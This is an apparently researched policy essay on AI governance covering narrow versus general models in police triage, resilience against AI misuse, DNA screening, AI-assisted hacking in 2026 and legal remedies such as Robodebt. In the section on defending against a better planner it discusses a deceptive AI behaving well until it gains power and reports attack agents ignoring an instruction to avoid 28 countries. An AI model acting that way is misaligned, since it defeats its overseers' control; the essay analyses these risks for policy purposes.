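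Many organisations seem to favour systems built to a stated purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that tools for predicting crime, insurance claims or child maltreatment mostly use decades-old statistical methods and a few hand-picked inputs. A major reason is that testers cannot foresee every condition in which a more complex model might have to work. The paper's example is a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in internal tests but did much worse in hospitals. A clear purpose did not make the tool good, but it let researchers discover the problem by comparing the tool's warnings with the patients who developed sepsis.

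### A police force chooses a tool

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) apply the specification argument to policing. A police force might receive hundreds of reports a week about children and vulnerable adults who may be at risk, and want software to help decide which ones officers should read first.

It could commission a narrow model, for which developers would collect old reports, mark the ones that ended in serious harm, and train the model to give each new report a risk score. Or someone could write a prompt asking a general language model to summarise each report and recommend a priority. The prompt could be in use the same afternoon, without labelled records or specialist staff.

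| | Narrow model that gives a score | General model that writes an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A defined outcome, such as serious harm within a year | A prompt, with no agreed standard for a good assessment |
| Accuracy | Missed cases and false alarms, counted on old reports | Reviewers' judgements about facts, omissions and emphasis |
| Bias | Differences in error rates between ethnic groups, sexes or ages | Differences in wording as well, which take close reading to find |
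| Reasons | The effect of changing each input on the score | An explanation that may not match how the model reached its answer |
| Responsibility | The officer weighs the score against other information | The officer may simply adopt the model's analysis |
| Evidence from elsewhere | Studies of other tools that do the same job | Broad findings about language models, which may not apply |

Accuracy is harder to measure in a written assessment, partly because the assessment can mislead without containing a false statement, for example by leaving out an earlier assault. Bias is also harder to measure in prose. A model might call people from one ethnic group "aggressive" and people from another "distressed" for the same behavior. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Bai and colleagues in which models that passed direct tests for bias still associated race with criminality, and this affected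 their later decisions.

A model's account of its reasoning doesn't solve the problem. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such accounts often leave out what determined the answer. They can still persuade a busy officer. Relins and Birks also point to experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiments tested political persuasion, so they are weaker evidence about police summaries.

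The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the output. Relins and Birks call this incoherent when the model does the officer's own analytical work, because a proper check means doing the work again. Their claim is somewhat overstated, because an officer can quickly check whether an address in a summary matches the original report. But the officer has to read the whole report to notice that the summary left out an assault, and then the software has saved no time.

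Narrow tools take money, data and expertise to build, so police forces build few of them and auditors have some chance of keeping up. With a general model, each new use requires only a new prompt. A use that seems trivial can also become important later, for instance if a supervisor relies on a routine summary when deciding whether a child needs protection.

Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice. The outcome that developers choose for a model to predict may also be a bad measure of danger. Police records contain only reported harm, so a model could predict them accurately and still miss people who never call the police.

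Relins and Birks recommend that police forces prefer a narrow tool when they have the data, methods and expertise to build one. They expect that forces often will lack these, and want forces that choose a general model to record why. They also want forces to pause operational use of general models until there is enough evidence about each kind of use, and want an independent regulator with the power to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

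### Testing one use at a time

Supporters of general models can reply that nobody has to test a model for every possible purpose. The police force could tell the general model to answer only "high", "medium" or "low", run it on the same past reports, and compare its error rates with those of the narrow model. The two models would be about equally easy to test on that task.

Relins and Birks would still class this restricted tool as general-purpose because of the model inside it. Their classification is a useful warning about hidden associations, but the measured error rates are still just as informative. They partly concede this when they call evaluation for specific policing uses "a concrete and achievable standard".

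The developer of a general model can change it at any time, so a test of one use may be a poor guide to how the next version performs. A force can also skip the testing, because the model appears to work before anyone has checked it. Regulators could address both problems by requiring organisations to state each use and test it again after every significant update. The specification argument would then support rules on how people use general models more than a ban on building them.

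Developers can specify what a system must achieve without specifying how. This answers another objection, that specification has already failed for language and vision. Programmers never managed to write adequate rules for recognising a face, and machine learning succeeded because it learned from examples instead. But two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so a tester can count a facial recognition system's mistakes without knowing how it works.

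*A Case for Specialisation* acknowledges that it is hard even to define success in translation, drafting emails or moderating content, and gives two reasons. Some tasks are so complex that a program to check whether another program does them correctly might need more than a million lines of code. For others, such as moderating hate speech, people disagree about the right answer.

Its solution is to specify who decides and how. Societies have never agreed on the correct punishment for every crime, but their constitutions and courts provide a way to set one. WeBuildAI, a system for allocating food donations, similarly gave donors, recipients, volunteers and the charity a vote on who should receive the food. Such procedures can make a decision more legitimate, but a tester can't use them to check whether a translation is right.

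A purpose-built translation model has the same difficulty, so the specification argument gives less reason to prefer narrow models for open-ended language work. Where people can check the answers, they can also test a general model on the same job. The narrow model's clearest remaining advantage is that its developers must define the job before building it, while the buyer of a general model can put off defining the job indefinitely.

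## Reducing harm in the institutions around AI

Another approach is to make the rest of society less vulnerable to harm from AI, regardless of which systems developers build. For example, a bank that phones its customers back before making large transfers can catch a fraudster using a cloned voice, whichever model cloned it.

### Where each measure cuts the chain

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of five steps. A developer creates a capability, people obtain it, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general model to write "spear phishing" emails, fraudulent messages tailored to their recipients. The first harm occurs when someone at an arms manufacturer falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files.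 The wider damage occurs if a foreign government buys the stolen weapon plans and copies the weapon.

Limits on training or access act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act on later steps adaptation, and divide them into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds.

| Link in the chain | Kind of measure | Against phishing | Against an attack on a power grid |
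|---|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | Limits on development | Developers train models to refuse harmful requests | Developers avoid building models with strong hacking skills |
| Someone obtains it | Limits on access | Companies close the accounts of customers who break the rules | Companies release a model in stages |
| The person uses it | Avoidance | Employers keep staff contact details private | Countries agree to help prosecute one another's hackers |
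| The attack reaches its target | Defence | Software warns staff about suspicious emails | Operators share warnings and use AI to defend their networks |
| The damage spreads | Remedy | False documents on the server mislead whoever buys the files | Spare equipment and repair plans keep the power on |

A prison sentence comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because its main purpose here is to deter people. Compensation is a remedy, though the prospect of paying it also discourages carelessness.

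Several imperfect measures can together prevent most of the damage. If avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops four out of five of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, then 5 per cent of the original damage remains (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). This calculation holds only if the measures fail independently, and an attacker who steals a security manager's password may get past several at once.

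Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will matter more over time because reproducing a given capability keeps getting cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computation than GPT-3 required. A rule against a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller organisations, and perhaps eventually to individuals. They still see adaptation as a complement to limits on models.

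### Resilience before restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should make resilience, the capacity to deal with shocks and limit the harm they do, their main strategy for AI. They want governments to reject policies that limit who can obtain powerful general models, and they want these models to be widely available so that defenders can use them.

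They argue first that whether a capability is harmful depends on context the model usually lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or phishing. If it refuses every such request, honest users don't get help, and an attacker can still split the work into innocent-looking requests. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training defend against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

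They also think restrictions are brittle, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and a country that relies on keeping such models scarce has little to fall back on if one leaks. Scarcity is also risky because a flaw in a model that many products share exposes all of them. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for a similar reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that experts will keep disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, so governments should prefer policies that help no matter who is right. They sort resilience measures into four groups. Three should help in any case: protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press; building expertise in government and research on risks; and setting up direct defences, such as early-warning systems. The fourth includes releasing open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence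 harder to control.

Their view has changed since then. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they accepted that AI might upset that balance and put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They also accepted that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, but still opposed giving governments lasting control over which models companies can release. They cited as a warning the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which later became the foundation of online banking.

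In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) qualified the normal-technology framework in July, saying it is correct "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, how close AI is to such self-improvement. The 2025 essay said that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy changes, but the 2026 announcement says that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time. They still expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and regard resilience as the most neglected defence.

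### How long defenders have

Resilience takes time to build. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes the most advanced models, which keep getting more expensive to train, from any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach. A government can keep track of the few organisations that can afford the most advanced models, but not everyone who can afford last year's capabilities, which may be enough for a terrorist. Toner calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, because defenders can use it to prepare.

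The length of the buffer depends largely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe gave a similar estimate for the gap between closed and open-weight models.

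Suppose downloadable models lag the best closed models by four months. On 1 January, tests show that the best closed model can help an unskilled person break into hospital networks. By 1 May, anyone can download a model that does the same. Software companies finish repairing the flaws on 1 March, but hospitals need another four months to install the repairs, so they remain unprotected until 1 July, two months after attackers can download the model.

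Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by improving forecasts or delaying the capability's spread. If testers had predicted the capability by 1 November, the hospitals could have finished by 1 May. Delaying its spread would here mean holding back the open-weight model for two months. Toner supports such short delays but opposes trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely. Hospitals could also close the gap by installing repairs in two months instead of four, which would require money and staff but no limits on AI.

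The example assumes that attackers can't use the closed model before 1 May. If its developer sells it to the public and the safeguards fail, there is hardly any buffer. Toner also warns that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking, or that several new threats may arrive at once. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in such a world.

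### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic code can order the DNA from companies that make it. To screen an order, the company's software compares it with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, staff find out who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and they can refuse to supply it. In Bernardi's scheme, screening is avoidance because it denies the attacker something essential. It works the same way whether the customer got help from a general model, a narrow biology model or a textbook.

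Screening is a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose. AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Other people have a chance to intervene when the attacker tries to acquire any of these.

Screening protects people only if nearly every supplier does it, because a customer turned away by one company can try another. Software that looks for known sequences may also miss a new one that does the same damage. This matters more now that both specialised models and general ones such as GPT-6 can design proteins. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to judge how risky new compounds are, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous ones with AI's help, so that they find the gaps before attackers do.

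Timing is a bigger problem. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. If open-weight models are only months behind, that buffer has probably ended. Toner also lists measures that would limit an outbreak if screening failed, including disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many pathogens. But new vaccines usually take years to develop, much longer than a buffer of a few months.

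One big advantage of screening is that relatively few companies make DNA to order, whereas millions of organisations have to install their own software fixes.

### The intrusions of October 2026

In September 2026, Johnson reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts thought familiar security measures and policies could largely control the risks from language models.

Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describe a hacking campaign that began on 31 August. One person used AI agents to break into 395 organisations in 48 countries, according to the security company GreyNoise, and half of the victims were schools. The agents exploited software flaws that had been public for only four days. They ran on a cheap open-weight model, so restricting only the most advanced models would not have prevented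 the attack.

In October, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, leaked before a fix was available. PHP's developers scheduled emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to use the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Attackers then obtained password data from a European government body, and there were signs that they had used AI agents (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)). Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reported targets in four countries and 24 compromised firewalls.

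A security fix doesn't help until people have installed all of it. The volunteers behind the operating system Alpine Linux had upgraded GitLab, the program that manages their code, but a serious flaw remained in the Ruby software it runs on. They discovered this when they rebuilt the server after an attempted break-in, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

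*Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes how criminals broke into a company that provides computer services to the shipping industry and used that access to enter the networks of more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies. Stronger barriers between the supplier's network and its customers' networks would have limited the damage, whether or not the criminals used AI.

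By the end of November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" attacks with AI tools on federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, adds that the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture had all recently disclosed breaches. CISA would not say how many federal agencies the AI tools had affected, so it is unclear how many of these breaches involved AI. The agency thinks the tools let hackers attack more organisations, faster, but haven't changed their tactics. Canadian officials dealt with cases in which hackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it.

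Some defenders responded much faster than others. PHP's developers released their fix half a day after the first attempts Amazon recorded. CISA's advisory on the AI tools came about six weeks later, although the FBI and Microsoft had been warning about some of them for weeks. Firms that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches over the past month than last year. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote on 30 October that the strain on such firms "seems like the system working", since more people were coming in to repair the internet. That view was reasonable in October but harder to hold a month later, when Reuters reported that overwhelmed firms were turning victims away.

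These events support Narayanan and Kapoor's diagnosis better than their order of priorities. In May they had identified schools and small government agencies as poorly defended, and attackers soon broke into hundreds of schools. Ordinary defences were worth having because the attackers' tactics were still ordinary ones. But the attacks came within months, while schools and agencies need years to rebuild their defences. Saxe's argument that defenders have the advantage, because they outnumber attackers and have far more computing power, may hold for large technology companies, but a school has few security staff and hardly any spare computing power. In December, Leiserson (2026) told two congressional subcommittees in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* that the country needed their leadership "to shore up our institutions".

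A short delay in releasing capable open-weight models would have fitted Toner's strategy and might have helped, if institutions had used the extra time.

### Do mitigation and general models compete for money?

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* cites much smaller sums for resilience to AI than for data centres. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge, which also covers other causes, is a twentieth of the $500 billion pledged for the Stargate data centres. If Stargate spent its money evenly over four years, it would spend the equivalent of the UK AI Security Institute's £4 million in seed grants in less than half an hour.

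This comparison exaggerates the difference, because most harm mitigation is not labelled as AI-related. It includes a bank's fraud team and a hospital's backup computers, which their owners would pay for anyway. The Stargate figure also consists of pledges rather than money already spent. A better measure, used in climate policy, is the share of climate finance that goes to adaptation, which the OECD estimated in 2023 at 27 per cent, as Bernardi and colleagues note. The equivalent for AI would be adaptation's share of spending on AI's risks, not of all investment in AI.

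Mitigation and general models probably don't compete for the same money. Investors fund data centres because they expect a return, and they can't earn one by improving a school's password security. If a government banned larger general models, most of that money would probably go into other profitable businesses. It would reach schools and hospitals only if the government taxed or borrowed it. Public research budgets are different, since a grant for general AI can replace one for disease monitoring.

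Harm mitigation competes with AI companies for some workers, such as skilled security researchers, who can usually earn more at an AI company than at a power company. But most of the people needed to install software patches, train staff and check DNA orders would never have trained a large model. Some capabilities research also helps defenders directly, for example by producing models that find flaws before attackers do.

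Restrictions and resilience may compete for scarce political attention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience has lost out in the United States because it requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and then many agencies to work together. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily, and it is satisfying to put the burden on the firms that create the risk. They worry that restrictions will therefore be adopted instead of better defences. This is a real danger, but the two policies can also support each other, because a temporary restriction gives defenders time and better defences limit the damage if the restriction fails.

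### Defending against a better planner

All of this assumes people can predict what an attacker will do. A common objection is that no institution can adapt to a system that plans better than it does. Such a system would study the defences and look for an attack that defeats them all at once, so the multiplication in the earlier example would no longer be valid.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give a system power only after it has proved reliable in less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could behave well until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can study, partly by examining the model's internals. Their reply works best for systems that cautious organisations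 choose to adopt. As they point out in the 2026 essay, an attacker can skip that slow process. The person behind the August campaign simply set the agents loose, and the agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

Another reply is in the title of Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Even a brilliant plan needs money, materials and access to places, and some defences deny these without anyone having to outwit the planner. A time lock on a bank vault works even against a thief who can persuade the staff to help, because they can't open it early. A water pump that can only be operated by hand is hard to attack through a computer network. Defences that rely on someone's judgement, such as a manager who approves payments, are much weaker against a system that is good at persuasion. The objection is therefore a reason to choose defences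 that don't rely on judgement, though few institutions could run entirely on them.

Using AI to defend against AI helps only if the defenders can trust their own system. Aguirre warns that institutions can also hand over control to AI without being attacked. Bernardi and colleagues include this gradual loss of control among their examples. A bank's time lock doesn't prevent it if the bank chooses to let the AI set the lock.

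Toner says that the case for adaptation buffers is about misuse by people, and is much less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than we are. Narayanan's "unless and until" allows for a similar limit. Under either position, someone who expects such machines soon could support most of the resilience agenda and also want limits on general models. That person would reject the fourth group of measures, the release of powerful open models, because nobody could recall the copies if recursive self-improvement made one of those models dangerous.

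## How people harmed by AI get a remedy

When defences fail, people need a way to undo the damage or be compensated for it. Suppose a welfare office tells a former student to repay A$5,000, and the figure comes from software that confused two people with the same name. The student has to find out that software produced the figure, learn why, and object to somebody who can cancel the debt. The office then has to refund anything the student has already paid and correct its records, or the debt may reappear next year. It should also look for other people with the same problem.

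| Step | What it needs | Where it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A record of which decisions involve software, and a letter that mentions it | The information is in small print, or nobody sends it |
| Explanation | The person's data, the version of the system and the reasons for its result | The organisation never stored them, or treats them as trade secrets |
| Contest | A complaints office or tribunal, enough time to object, and legal aid | People miss the letter or can't find old documents |
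| Reversal | A person with the authority to overrule the system | The reviewer can only check that staff followed the procedure |
| Correction | A list of everyone the same fault affected, and of everyone who received the wrong data | The organisation fixes one file and keeps the fault |
| Compensation | Proof of loss, and a court or claims scheme that can make somebody pay | Small losses don't justify a lawsuit, and distress is hard to price |

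A failure at one step can make the others useless. If four out of five people get through each of the six steps, only about a quarter get through all of them (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). That is why *Against AI Half Measures* (Hartzog, Richards and colleagues) calls transparency a half measure that does not produce accountability on its own.

Getting a remedy depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a centre for technology law in Sydney, wants public bodies to record which of them made each automated decision and to have to prove it was right. The student would then not have to show that a debt from years ago never existed. ACOSS, Australia's main welfare advocacy group, adds in its *Submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) that notices should explain how to challenge the decision.

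### Algorithmic recourse

Machine-learning researchers use "algorithmic recourse" in a much narrower sense, to mean the smallest change in a person's data that would alter a model's decision. If a model *f* rejects someone with data *x*, they look for the change *a* that takes the person the least effort and makes *f*(*x* + *a*) an acceptance. They consider only changes the person can make, which rules out becoming younger.

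Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding half their income, in thousands of euros, to twice their years in the job and subtracting their debts, also in thousands. It approves any score of 20 or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000, debts of €10,000 and three years in the job scores 20 + 6 − 10 = 16. The applicant could reach 20 by earning €8,000 more, paying off €4,000 of debt or staying in the job for two more years. Paying off the debt is probably the easiest for someone who can save €500 a month, because it would take eight months.

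This advice is useful if the data are right, but suppose €8,000 of the debt belongs to somebody else. The applicant's true score is then 24, and the lender should have approved the loan. Under algorithmic recourse, the advice is still to pay off €4,000, although the applicant owes only €2,000. Legal recourse would correct the file and reverse the refusal.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover welfare payments. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight. The system took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what each person had reported.

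For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lose the job and spend the other half on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. Their income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would count A$1,000 as unreported income for each fortnight on benefits.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

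Recourse failed from the start. The letters did not explain the basis of the debts, so people could hardly tell whether a debt was wrong (University of Technology Sydney, 2023). A government summary of the later public inquiry, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, reports that about 60 per cent of recipients in a 2015 pilot did not respond when officials tried to contact them. When people sent no further information, the government used the averages to claim the money.

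People who appealed often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that debts calculated by averaging were accurate. It accepted averaging in another 114, without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. In March 2017, the law professor Terry Carney, then a tribunal member, ruled that the method was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. The department kept using averaging and did not appeal his rulings. First-tier hearings were private, but an appeal would have made the cases public. The tribunal could cancel a person's debt, but nobody made the department apply the tribunal's reasoning to other people's debts.

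The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have done that. But officials at first withheld legal advice from 2014 that this use of averaging was unlawful. When they handed it over about a week later, they falsely claimed that the scheme's designers had changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's 2017 report relied heavily on an official assurance that the scheme was lawful.

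Compensation came late. Besides refunds, the 2021 settlement provided A$112 million for about 394,000 people, an average of at most A$263 each after the approved legal costs. The judge thought the claims for negligence, including those for distress, were weak. After lawyers appealed, the court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the amount it had tried to collect.

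The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain-language explanations of automated decisions, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended a body to audit such systems and a way to bring important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. These last two measures would have addressed the worst failure, the refusal to correct similar cases.

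Correcting mistakes is a large job even when a department admits them. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes a separate set of unlawful welfare debts, worth A$4.31 billion and affecting almost three million people. The department has to recalculate all of them, including the 91 per cent that people had already repaid.

In April 2026, the Australian politician Kate Chaney warned in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that staff had little capacity to override new automated tools in aged care and disability support. If she is right, people affected by those tools may again be unable to appeal to anyone who can change the result.

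### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether applicants had Dutch nationality. The regulator called this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

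The greatest damage came next, when officials often demanded the whole benefit back from parents who could not prove a small part of the year's childcare costs. A parent who had received €12,000 and lacked a receipt for €300 could owe the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this approach until October 2019.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The government has since recognised more than 40,000, each entitled to at least €30,000, so the minimum payments total more than €1.2 billion.

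In Australia, the tribunal often got the law right, but the department ignored its decisions. The Dutch courts were harder to ignore, but for years they applied the harsh rule themselves, and even a proper route of appeal is of little use when the rule being applied is unjust.

Both governments' systems harmed people despite being much narrower than a general-purpose model. Robodebt was a set of fixed business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was not technically AI. The Dutch model did one job, and officials made the decisions. Robodebt's simplicity did make its fault easier to prove, because anyone who understood averages could see it. If a general model had written a separate assessment of each person, there might have been no single formula for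 Carney to rule against.

### European law in December 2026

Several European Union (EU) laws help with different steps of getting a remedy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. The Act's "high-risk" category includes many systems used for hiring, credit and public benefits.

| Law | What it provides | When it applies |
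|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Explanation, human review and a chance to contest fully automated decisions | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Notice that an organisation is using a high-risk system to make or support a decision | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | A right to complain to the authority that enforces the Act | Since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Formally since 2 August 2026, but perhaps not usable until 2 December 2027 |
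| AI Liability Directive | Easier proof in claims based on fault | Never; the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Compensation for some harm from defective products, including software | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. With a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

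*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, Europe's largest consumer organisation, describes the case of a woman who could not get a phone contract because an algorithm had judged her financially unreliable. Dun & Bradstreet Austria refused to explain the result, partly on grounds of trade secrecy. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind such a result. The court added that explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. Such an explanation is close to algorithmic recourse, and would help the loan applicant only if it also revealed the €10,000 debt figure.

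The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap, because an organisation can have an employee make the final decision. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by treating a credit score as a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, as the Dutch officials did, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the explanation.

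The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the dates of Articles 85 and 86 but postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as credit and benefits. The postponed chapter includes the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a company can argue that nobody can use Article 86 until then. The duty to give notice is also postponed, so for now nobody has to tell people about any right they may have to an explanation of AI decisions.

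The Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2030 deadline appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market, so a welfare agency that buys a new system in 2028 should have to comply immediately. However, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, from the law firm Cooley, presents 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' systems generally.

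Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions have no such limit. Laws about automated decisions therefore protect people from some harmful systems that laws about AI do not cover.

BEUC wants organisations to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons quickly if they refuse to explain one. People could then use the explanation in a complaint under Article 85. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) already covers how companies should respond to requests under Article 86.

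The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI output or failure behind the harm, unless the company showed otherwise. Without the directive, compensation claims based on fault depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

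Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss, but not damage to property or loss of data used only for work.

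It would not help the loan applicant, because it does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The applicant could claim compensation under the GDPR, but would have to show that somebody broke its rules and that the breach caused the loss.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American loan applicants have had a fairly complete route to a remedy for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, and the agency usually has 30 days to investigate. Applicants can sue for damages if a lender or agency breaks these rules.

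This system would help the applicant with €8,000 of somebody else's debt, because the lender would give "too much debt" as the reason and the report would show where the figure came from. But the law does not require the lender to reconsider the loan once the report is corrected, so the applicant may have to apply again. The system also depends on rules written for one industry, and nobody has to send a similar notice when a general assistant gives someone bad financial advice.

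### Incident reports and insurance

Individual complaints are a slow way to find a fault that affects many people, as Robodebt showed. Incident reporting can find it sooner because companies have to tell a regulator about serious failures even if nobody complains. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, but this article has the same timing problem as Article 86.

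Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* lists the harms that make an incident serious under the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act uses the same definition for general-purpose models, although its drafters had complete systems in mind. A developer might therefore not have to report an alarming discovery about a model if none of the listed harms has occurred yet.

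Reports help injured people only if the regulator acts on them. They don't lead to compensation by themselves, and victims learn nothing from them if the regulator keeps them confidential.

Insurance helps with the last step by making sure there is money to pay. It works best when losses are independent. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a €100,000 claim, it expects about 10 claims a year, costing €1 million, and would almost never have more than 20. If all 1,000 companies rely on the same general model and a fault in it affects them together, the average is unchanged, but one year in a hundred brings €100 million in claims, which an insurer that charged only enough for an average year could not pay.

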